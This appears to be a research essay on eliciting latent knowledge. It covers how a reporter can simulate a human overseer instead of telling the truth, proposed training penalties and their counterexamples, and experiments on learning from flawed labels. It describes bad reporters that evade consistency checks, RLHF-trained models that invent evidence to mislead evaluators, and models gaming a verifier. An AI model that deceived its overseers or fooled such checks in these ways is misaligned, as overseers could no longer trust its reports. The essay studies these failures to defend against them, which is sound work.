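The standard method assumes that the person saw everything, so when the observations are a fixed function of events, it learns to value each sequence by how good it looks to the person, much as a human simulator answers according to how things look. Lang and colleagues prove that if developers knew B exactly and had unlimited choices to learn from, those choices would determine G up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. A change to G belongs to the ambiguity if it leaves every expected value (BG)(o) the same and could come from adding up rewards for individual states of the world.

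The vault shows how serious this can be. Suppose a reassuring video leaves the overseer 99.99% sure that the diamond is real, and that the choices fix the expected value of such a video at 1:

$$0.9999\, g_{\text{real}} + 0.0001\, g_{\text{fake}} = 1.$$

The owners' actual values might be about 1.0001 for a real diamond and 0 for a fake. But values of 0 for a real diamond and 10,000 for a fake also satisfy the equation. Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can determine from these choices which pair is right.

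In some settings the ambiguity disappears. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs software and can print a long log to prove that it succeeded. There, no change to G that leaves the person's choices the same can be produced by adding up rewards for individual states, so the choices determine G up to a constant. In the vault, a comparable assumption would be that the owners value a copy equally whether or not they can recognise it. We could then infer the value of hidden copies from scenes with obvious ones.

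The researchers tested the idea on a simulated person in four small settings. The standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the person's limited view found it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted some remaining ambiguity. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developers' picture of B cause only small errors in G.

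People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore assumes that they form beliefs about features of what happened, and that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Feedback again determines the values up to an ambiguity, which disappears for a class of belief models that the paper calls complete. The result assumes that developers know everything about how the person gives feedback except the values.

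A truthful reporter could use a model of the overseer in a similar way. It would state that the diamond is there and separately predict that the overseer will write "no" because of the glare. Training would compare only the prediction with the label, so the 194-bit penalty would disappear, leaving only the bits needed to specify the model of the overseer. But somebody has to supply that model, because the labels fit both a careless overseer in a vault full of diamonds and an accurate overseer in a vault where glare accompanies theft. Lang and colleagues cite a similar result about values by Mindermann and Armstrong, who showed that, without further assumptions, developers can't use a person's choices alone to learn both what the person wants and how they choose.

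### ELK's remedies for bad labels

Christiano and colleagues note that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will prefer the human simulator, which copies the mistake. They leave this problem out of their main argument and discuss it in an appendix. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected it to be a central obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI, reasoning that the best predictor of the labels always models the person who supplied them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a training method that favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect will also favour it when the labels contain few enough errors.

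The description-length rule gives a sense of how small the tolerable error rate is. Suppose the truthful reporter takes 100 fewer bits to specify than the simulator. With 1,000 labels, the rule still favours the truthful reporter if there are 12 learnable errors, which save the simulator about 94 bits, but not if there are 13, which save it just over 100. With a million labels, the rule favours the truthful reporter only if there are five or fewer. The tolerable error rate falls from 1.2% to 0.0005%.

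One remedy is therefore to train the reporter on fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that if 10,000 are enough, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable. They warn that the methods used to reduce the number of labels mustn't favour the simulator. Letting the reporter reuse the predictor's parameters might do so, because a good predictor probably already contains a model of how people think. The hardest cases may also need many labels, since the honest reporter is relatively complex there.

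Another remedy is to penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong. The developers generate a second answer to the same question, and the reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. An overseer looking at glare might admit that neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly worse, so the true answer would get a loss of 0. If 20 of the 30 bad labels stopped penalising the true answer, the remaining ten would favour the simulator by about 80 bits, less than the truthful reporter's 100-bit advantage.

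This works badly when the answers are probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a 10% forecast that it would stay isn't clearly worse than a 90% forecast, because unlikely things happen. The proposed solution is for the predictor to pick one definite course of events and for the reporter to answer questions about it. Repeating this many times recovers the probabilities.

A forgiving loss doesn't help when the overseer is confident and wrong. For such cases, Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out ways the human might be mistaken. The human could then decline to judge, which does no harm as long as enough confident judgments remain. They think people can reach error rates as low as one in a billion on some questions if something alerts them to possible mistakes. They also expect the critic to find its task fairly easy, since an AI that can predict both the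 truth and the human's judgment must be able to tell where the two differ. This suggests that the critic could notice a mistake, but whether training would make it mention the mistake depends partly on whether people can check its warnings.

Labelling every example with extreme care would be expensive, so the last proposal is to concentrate on the few labels that matter most. A single learnable error among a billion labels gives the simulator an advantage of about 31 bits, which could be enough for training to favour it over the honest reporter if the two are otherwise close. Developers could collect scenes in which the two reporters would disagree, then find the labels responsible for the answers in those scenes. They could do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. They could then relabel these examples more carefully or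 discard them. Relabelling seems safer, because discarding them might remove correct labels that favour the honest reporter, such as one for a theft that a human operator staged.

All of these remedies depend on the training method being somewhat biased towards the honest reporter, a bias that the bad labels would otherwise outweigh. Christiano and colleagues give this as one reason to treat data quality as the less urgent problem. Ordinary training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels, so developers probably have to change the training method, and they may not know what kind of labels the new method needs until they have done so.

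## What chooses between reporters that fit the labels equally well

When several reporters match every label, the choice between them depends on the learning method's own preferences, or inductive bias. Gradient descent may find some kinds of solution more easily than others. Developers can also add a regularizer, which penalises some feature of the model other than its mistakes. Training then minimises

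$$\text{total loss} = \text{answer loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where λ is a number that determines how much the penalty counts. If the human simulator and the direct translator both have an answer loss of zero, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

### Why translation might come naturally

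Optimists point out that the predictor has already computed what will happen in the vault, so the reporter may only need to find the result. A human simulator has to run a model of a person on every forecast video. If the predictor has a single internal feature for the diamond's location, reading that feature takes much less work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a related view that is common among machine learning researchers. On this view, developers can make a system honest early in training, and it will then stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates, while switching to dishonesty would take a bigger one.

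Christiano and colleagues take this optimism seriously and accept that large neural networks may mostly use the same concepts as people. But they think it is also possible that the networks do some reasoning that has no short explanation, and that such reasoning will become more common as the networks improve.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method. The breaker then describes a possible predictor, however unlikely, and a bad reporter that the method might produce for it. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or that the method would produce the translator instead. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose another method.

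In the breaker's counterexample, the bad reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must clearly know that it is wrong. The breaker can't use a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because Christiano and colleagues expect realistic regularization to rule it out. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about indifferent training methods allows reporters this arbitrary, so ELK's counterexamples have to meet a higher standard than the theorem's.

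The penalties in ELK target the human simulator, but the vault's owners also need to exclude a reporter that merely fits the observations. A "record-based reporter", for example, would take every sensor reading the predictor forecasts, use human concepts to find a world that would produce those readings, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers would reflect the unread door log but not the predictor's knowledge of a perfect fake.

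### Penalising complexity

Developers can penalise complexity by using weight decay, which discourages large parameters, or by stopping training early. They could also train a separate reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. A translator would then need only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of its model of a person.

This fails if the predictor is much larger than the human model. The simulator stays the same size however large the predictor gets, but the translator may have to grow. If the predictor represents fields instead of atoms, or atoms instead of solid objects, the translator needs more steps to identify a diamond from the predictor's variables.

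Christiano and colleagues give a precise example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to simple rules. They imagine people who see only how many live cells each large block of the grid contains. These people infer from the changing counts that there are objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell, so a translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, whereas a simulator only has to store how the object behaves. If an object were an irregular pattern of a million cells, storing the pattern would take about a million bits, while a single line might describe its behaviour.

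A complexity penalty wouldn't reliably exclude the record-based reporter either. This reporter needs a model of diamonds, cameras and door logs, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The reporter might even be smaller than the human simulator, because it doesn't have to model how people overlook things.

### Penalising computation time

Alternatively, developers could penalise the computation a reporter uses for each answer. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator looks up what the predictor has already inferred. But a lookup can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to read a great many of them.

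But the translator also has an advantage that may grow as the predictor does. To match the label of an operator who exploits an obscure flaw in the camera's software, a simulator has to search for the flaw, while the translator can reuse the predictor's search. This saves the translator more computation when the flaw is harder to find.

The counterexample is a training set with no hard searches. Adding hard problems helps only if the predictor has solved them. If a scene contains an encrypted message that would take far too long to decode, for example, the translator can't report what the message means either. Developers would need scenes that take a simulator a lot of computation to figure out but that the predictor has already solved. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that somebody could construct such a dataset, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier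 ones.

The record-based reporter has to check more readings than a simulator of someone who only watches the video, so a time penalty penalizes it more. But the time it takes depends on how many sensors there are and how hard their readings are to fit. With a large enough predictor and easy training scenes, it could still be faster than translation.

### Penalising late information

The predictor computes the forecast video last, after working out the events that lead to it. The human simulator needs the video, while the translator can use the earlier results. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation that produced the values it reads, plus any computation of its own.

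The example of the thief whose false picture later tears shows how this could help. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will tear, because that determines what the overseer will believe.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample involves a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no human will believe it did. A reporter can then save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it finds a good argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the human will think so. This shortcut gives correct answers in training scenes that people understand,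 so training may select it if it ever saves computation in those scenes.

The same shortcut works for a record-based reporter, though it may have to wait longer because it has to consider every sensor rather than just what the overseer notices. But if the robber acts only when no sensor will record the theft, the reporter can determine that "safe" will fit the record before it can determine whether the diamond is safe.

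A penalty that only partly works may still be useful, because the reporter with the shortcut still needs some ability to translate for cases where the shortcut doesn't apply. Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate parts, then discarding the shortcuts in use. They consider it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator in this way.

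### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives sensible answers.

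A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising its own predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against the memorised copy. It outputs nonsense if they differ and simulates a human if they match, so it works with only one predictor. The check takes very little time.

Memorising the predictor adds to the bits needed to specify a reporter, so combining this penalty with one for complexity may help. As an invented example, suppose a translator takes 3,000 bits to specify and a human simulator takes 1,000. If the predictor takes 5,000 bits, a simulator that memorises it needs 6,000, so the translator is simpler. If the predictor takes only 500 bits, the memorising simulator needs 1,500 and is simpler than the translator.

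A huge predictor can still have a short description. For example, a simulation of physics might apply the same few laws to every atom. It would also need a starting arrangement of atoms, which could take a long description because it has to include people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work but say the question isn't completely settled.

This penalty affects a record-based reporter in almost the same way as it affects a human simulator. The record-based reporter depends on where the predictor represents every sensor's readings, not just the video, so it works with somewhat fewer predictors than the human simulator does. It can also memorise its own predictor.

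### Penalising inconsistency across scenes

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it is probably simulating a person.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. The vault stops a robber from taking the diamond only 1% of the time. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access a particular location in the computer's memory. This corrupts the camera 49% of the time, so that nothing seems to have happened, and the predictor takes this into account. A person can see the memory access but thinks the chance of tampering is only 1%.

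With these plans, the video looks safe about half the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes and a safe diamond in 1%. The two are independent, so they occur together in about 0.5%. The simulator explains each safe-looking video as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations and almost never needing both. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of scenes and a safe diamond in about 25%, but both together in well under 1%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6%, so the much smaller overlap is evidence that the reporter is inferring events from the video.

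A bad reporter could learn to hide this evidence. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for suspicious patterns and change answers to remove them. It would have to find where the human model makes bad forecasts. Running the predictor on many scenes would take a lot of compute, but a smaller model might reveal the same errors. Even if the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, the reporter could use a model only twice the human model's size.

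Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and admit that some check might give the translator a large speed advantage.

This penalty would catch some record-based reporters, including the random-seed reporter, which picks worlds using human probabilities and so would show the same missing overlap in its answers. But many worlds fit each record, and a record-based reporter could choose among them so that its answers pass the check. It might report tampering in 29% of the scenes and a safe diamond in 29%, with both in about 8.6%. These answers are independent and account for every reassuring video, so they pass, but the reporter could still assign the explanations to scenes at random.

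### The 2022 prize

ARC's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample ARC had listed, which is easier than solving ELK. ARC said that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and it described problems with each main family of ideas.

One family of proposals would require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Developers could, for example, penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer suddenly changes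 from "gone" to "safe", while the translator's stays "gone". A record-based reporter's answer might change too, if no other sensor detects the theft. But a translator's answers might also have to change suddenly in other cases, because the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning.

Another family of approaches relies on the hope that a reporter that is honest early in training will stay honest. Developers would train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, and penalise each reporter for how much it differs from the last. But a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of making forecasts. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking cells and later add a separate model of whole objects. Even if the new model has little influence at first, an honest reporter would need a complete new part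 to translate it, and adding a human simulator may be simpler. The resulting reporter could translate some of the predictor's information and simulate a human for the rest.

The other main proposals fail in more varied ways.

| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into predictors of human behaviour | A simulator contains a model of a person. | The simulator can be scrambled so that nothing else can reuse the model. |
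| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | A simulator needs the forecast video. | What a person will believe may depend on fewer values than the truth does. |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove details that a simulator needs. | The shortest useful summary may describe only what a person would believe. |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | A translator's answers follow the predictor's own causes and effects. | The reporter can treat the change as a coded request and invent answers to match. |
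| Have the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning | An accurate description may get more useful help from the model. | The predictor can invent a situation that makes the model do an unrelated calculation. |

Some of these failures may not be feasible in practice. For example, ARC isn't sure that a reporter could compute the shortest summary efficiently enough, and it thinks the best compression would probably combine translation in some places with imitation of people in others. The random-seed reporter, or a more elaborate version of it, is a counterexample to proposals that reward a reporter for giving varied answers or for helping another AI.

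### ARC's research since 2021

In the 2021 report, Paul Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is solvable and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the researchers' whole view of the problem. His co-authors had different views. The researchers were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, though they admitted this approach was vague. For example, people expect an object to fall when someone lets go of it, and both reporters' answers would be consistent with this. The translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor tracks falling objects, whereas the simulator's would be consistent because it searches for explanations that match human expectations. If developers could identify these reasons, they could penalise reporters that rely on the second.

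By late 2022, this idea had become the Alignment Research Center's main approach to ELK. The center looked for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output, using small moving patterns in the Game of Life as a test case. Its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes most of the approaches in the original report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations, which derive a network's behaviour from its internal workings. He notes that people can count how many of a set of maths problems GPT-5.6 solves, but can't yet predict the number by analysing the network. An explanation of why a model does well in training might also let people predict when it will stop doing well. For example, a model might tell the truth only when its input seems to come from training.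 ARC would use such predictions to design a better loss. An explanation of a reporter might show whether its correct answers on easy scenes depend on the diamond or on what a person would conclude.

The plan relies on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

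This work is still far from handling the vault example. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the current goal as predicting a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on a sample of inputs. The Alignment Research Center has developed methods for some problems of this kind and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random parameters. Success on random networks wouldn't show that the methods work on a trained predictor, whose behaviour depends on what it has learned about the world.

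*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, from a critical series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises a problem much like the one ELK had with simplicity. An explanation of a model has to cover its scheming (hidden pursuit of its own goals), even if the scheming doesn't affect its performance in training. But the explanation can't also cover every other detail that doesn't affect performance, and preferring simple explanations doesn't ensure that the scheming is included. Someone at ARC replied that the answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

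### A guarantee or good odds

Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case guarantee because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also think that looking for counterexamples on paper is faster than running experiments, and that current models are too weak to show some of the problems.

The counterexamples mostly assume that simulating a person, or working backwards from the record, is simpler or faster than translating. ELK doesn't estimate how often that would be true, so the counterexamples don't show that typical training fails. If most predictors use features close to human concepts, ordinary training might produce a translator even though none of the penalties guarantees one. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* likes ARC's ideas but wants a less ambitious programme that tests its assumptions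 more. ARC replied that the comment was probably the best critique of its research on explanations so far.

Christiano's estimates are compatible with both approaches. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This estimate covers far more than reporters, but it implies that he thinks the methods will probably hold up until then, though developers may still apply them badly. He presents ARC's research as a backup plan. He also says that developers have only "very crude tools" for controlling how models generalise, so they may have few options if training produces the wrong kind of model.

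ELK includes a strategy for developers who need a reporter before anyone can guarantee a truthful one. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator would rarely raise an alarm that a human wouldn't, so a lone alarm probably comes from a reporter that has detected real tampering. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. A random-seed reporter in the group would also raise false alarms. Christiano and colleagues think the strategy might work in practice for an ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for large models that have learned to run their own internal optimization.

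## Experiments with labels that contain human-like errors

The theorems and counterexamples show which reporters training could produce. To find out which one it actually produces, researchers need questions whose true answers they know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that this rules out questions that are too hard for human experts, because nobody could score the results.

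Researchers choose a task whose answers they can check and keep the true answers out of training. They train the model on worse labels, which may come from a weaker model, people in a hurry or a rule that imitates a human mistake. In another version, the labels are correct but cover only easy questions. They then score the model against the true answers to see whether it copied the errors or corrected them.

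Overall accuracy isn't enough to identify the reporter. Suppose an overseer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 of them right. A perfect human simulator would also score 80%, but so would an honest reporter that gets a fifth of the questions wrong for reasons unrelated to the overseer's mistakes. The two differ only when the researchers separate the questions that the overseer got wrong:

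| Reporter | Accuracy where the overseer was right | Accuracy where the overseer was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect human simulator | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Honest reporter with unrelated gaps | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A low score in the third column might not mean that the reporter is simulating human errors, since questions that are hard for people may also be hard for the model. The most informative experiments include some independent evidence that the model internally represents the right answer.

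Most of these experiments can't distinguish an empirically adequate reporter from a truthful one. The model's input usually includes a whole sum or passage that determines the correct answer, so an answer that fits all of the input is also true.

### Strong students of weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weaker model in place of the human overseer. They fine-tuned a stronger model (trained it further) on the weaker model's labels. The stronger model could end up more accurate than the weaker one. Since it was given no other labels for the task, it must have corrected some of the weaker model's errors.

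Researchers often describe such results by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is how well the student would do after training on true labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students in later work have also fallen short of the ceiling, and confidently wrong labels can ruin training altogether when the kind of question changes.

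A student model that is more accurate than its teacher can't be simulating that teacher perfectly, but it might still copy most of the teacher's errors. The result is also weak evidence about whether the student would copy a person's errors, because large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and so get far more practice at predicting people than at predicting smaller models.

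Later theory offers one explanation of why students correct errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear, such as a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network. Let f be the true answer to each question and e the teacher's error, so that the labels are f + e. The student can represent only some patterns. Write P for the part of a function that the student can represent and Q for the part it can't. In the simplest case, a student trained to minimise squared error learns P(f + e), and the average squared errors are

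$$\text{teacher: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2.$$

The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. It beats the teacher if the errors it filters out are larger than the part of the truth it can't represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for instance, if the teachers' error consisted of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, the student inherited only the smaller part in the first world and only the larger part in the second, and the part of the truth it couldn't represent added 2 in both.

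This suggests that a careless overseer whose errors follow no pattern could be a better teacher than a more accurate one who consistently makes the same kind of error. Students may also correct their teachers' errors less as they become more capable. If a student could represent every pattern, Q would be zero and the student would copy its teacher exactly, and a human simulator is by definition able to represent the overseer's errors. However, Li and Cai's proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, where knowledge from earlier training may make the truth easier to learn than the errors.

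### Models that know the answer and give another

Mallen and colleagues built models that can answer correctly but have learned to make systematic mistakes. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with both true labels and labels that follow a plausible but wrong rule.

| Subject | Question | Rule behind the false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this the right sum? | "Yes" if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
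| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | "Yes" if it is the region's largest city |
| Science | Is this the answer to the question? | "Yes" if the words appear in the accompanying passage |
| Reviews | Is this review positive? | "Yes" if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Each prompt names a character, Alice or Bob, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to give true answers for Alice and false ones for Bob. They fine-tuned eight language models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The names work somewhat like the descriptions of evaluators in evaluation-conditioned training.

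A quirky model simulates Bob when his name is in the prompt. To find out whether it still represents the true answer internally, Mallen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity at one layer. A probe is a small reporter, and the quirky model is its predictor.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name and true labels, and then applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob's name. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against the truth, the best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for probes trained on true labels for Alice's prompts, so it recovered 75% of the gap between them.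 When the probes were trained on questions of every difficulty, the figure was 89%.

These results separate a reporter that tracks the truth from one that repeats what the model is about to output. Both would have fitted the training data, because the model's answers to Alice's questions are true. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers. This is encouraging for the direct translator, since a model trained to repeat somebody's mistakes can still contain usable information about what is true.

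The evidence is weaker on whether a reporter would simulate its own overseer, because the main tests trained the probes on correct labels. One test instead trained them on Bob's false labels. When the researchers applied these probes to Alice's prompts, the model's output was true, but the probes did not follow it. They had learned something closer to Bob's rule. A reporter may therefore generalise well from true labels on easy questions, but it can also learn a consistent error in its labels, even though the truth is available in the same activations.

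Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers instead of correcting them. They recorded the usual outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new pattern of outputs was. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95, without training on any examples of Bob's behaviour.

### Learning from wrong answers

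Quirky models make errors that follow simple rules, but real training data contains a mixture of mistakes. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) measured what happens when models imitate such data. They fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters, each on 50,000 questions and answers from the WebInstruct dataset, mostly about mathematics and science. They also trained versions on only the answers that the larger model GPT-4o had judged correct. In a third condition, they trained the models to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of the unfiltered answers instead of the answers themselves.

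The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered answers | Filtered answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 57.1% |

All three models got worse on average when they imitated the unfiltered answers. Scores fell most on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 85.4% to 59.5%. Some scores rose, and the averages are a little unstable because one of the six tests has only 30 questions. But the filtered answers, which came from the same collection, didn't lower any model's average, so the wrong answers are the most likely cause of the decline.

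*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of erroneous human supervision. That is imprecise, because language models had extracted the answers from educational websites and rewritten them, so many of the errors may not be human. The error rate is also unclear. Wang and colleagues put it at over 50%, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in the same subset to be correct.

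The experiment shows that accuracy was lower, but it provides little evidence about which kind of reporter the training produced. A simulator of the people and models behind WebInstruct would make the same kinds of mistakes as they do on the same kinds of questions. A model that had only picked up careless habits would make different mistakes, but its test scores would look the same. Telling them apart would require comparing the trained models' wrong answers with the ones WebInstruct's sources would have given.

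The success of the critiques is more relevant to ELK. The models saw the same wrong answers but learned to judge them, and every average rose. However, the judgments came from a stronger model than the ones being trained, and the vault's owners have no such model to judge answers for them.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) tests ways to improve a model that has been trained to imitate unreliable demonstrations. The usual next step is to train the model further on people's choices between pairs of answers. This failed when those people were unreliable too. Using the same comparisons to correct the training data, and then training on the corrected data, improved the models consistently, including in a setting with more realistic human errors. The gain in accuracy again leaves open whether the models' remaining errors matched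 the overseers'.

### More convincing without being more accurate

Besides imitating people, a model can learn from them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to give whatever answers they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better.

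In one task, on reading comprehension, the model Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked. Both tasks came with answers or tests that other people had prepared without a time limit, so the researchers knew which outputs were correct.

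Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task. They trained a general one on users' preferences from ChatbotArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and a specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human data to train a reward for programming. Their evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63).

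| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

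According to the evaluators' comments, arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves before training. After training, they were more consistent and used invented evidence that people found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote, even though training had not used those tests.

Here approval diverged from truth, and training moved the models toward approval. This is evidence against the hope that feedback from people in a hurry will produce a truthful reporter by default. But the models weren't quite human simulators, because a human simulator only predicts the overseer's conclusion, while these models changed it by supplying new evidence. They are closer to the search in the vault example, which finds plans that look good.

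The experiment also doesn't show that the models knew the right answers. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on many correctly labelled examples of the task, which made detection easier, whereas Wen and colleagues trained theirs on a pair of sentences about whether an AI is helpful. Models of this size may also not have known that their programs were wrong, in which case they had no such knowledge for a probe to detect.

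### Varying how systematic the errors are

None of these experiments compares learnable errors with random ones on the same task. The closest study found is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the human overseer with a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses the term "systematic" for a verifier's learnable errors, such as ones that depend on an answer's format. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. If the errors are random, they scale the learning signal by

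$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With error rates of 20% and 30%, J is 0.5, so training pushes the model in the right direction half as strongly as it would with error-free labels. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) similarly describes how independent errors in training labels average out over a large enough sample.

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums with several decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The effect was similar when the verifier systematically rejected right answers, because the models found another way to give them. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

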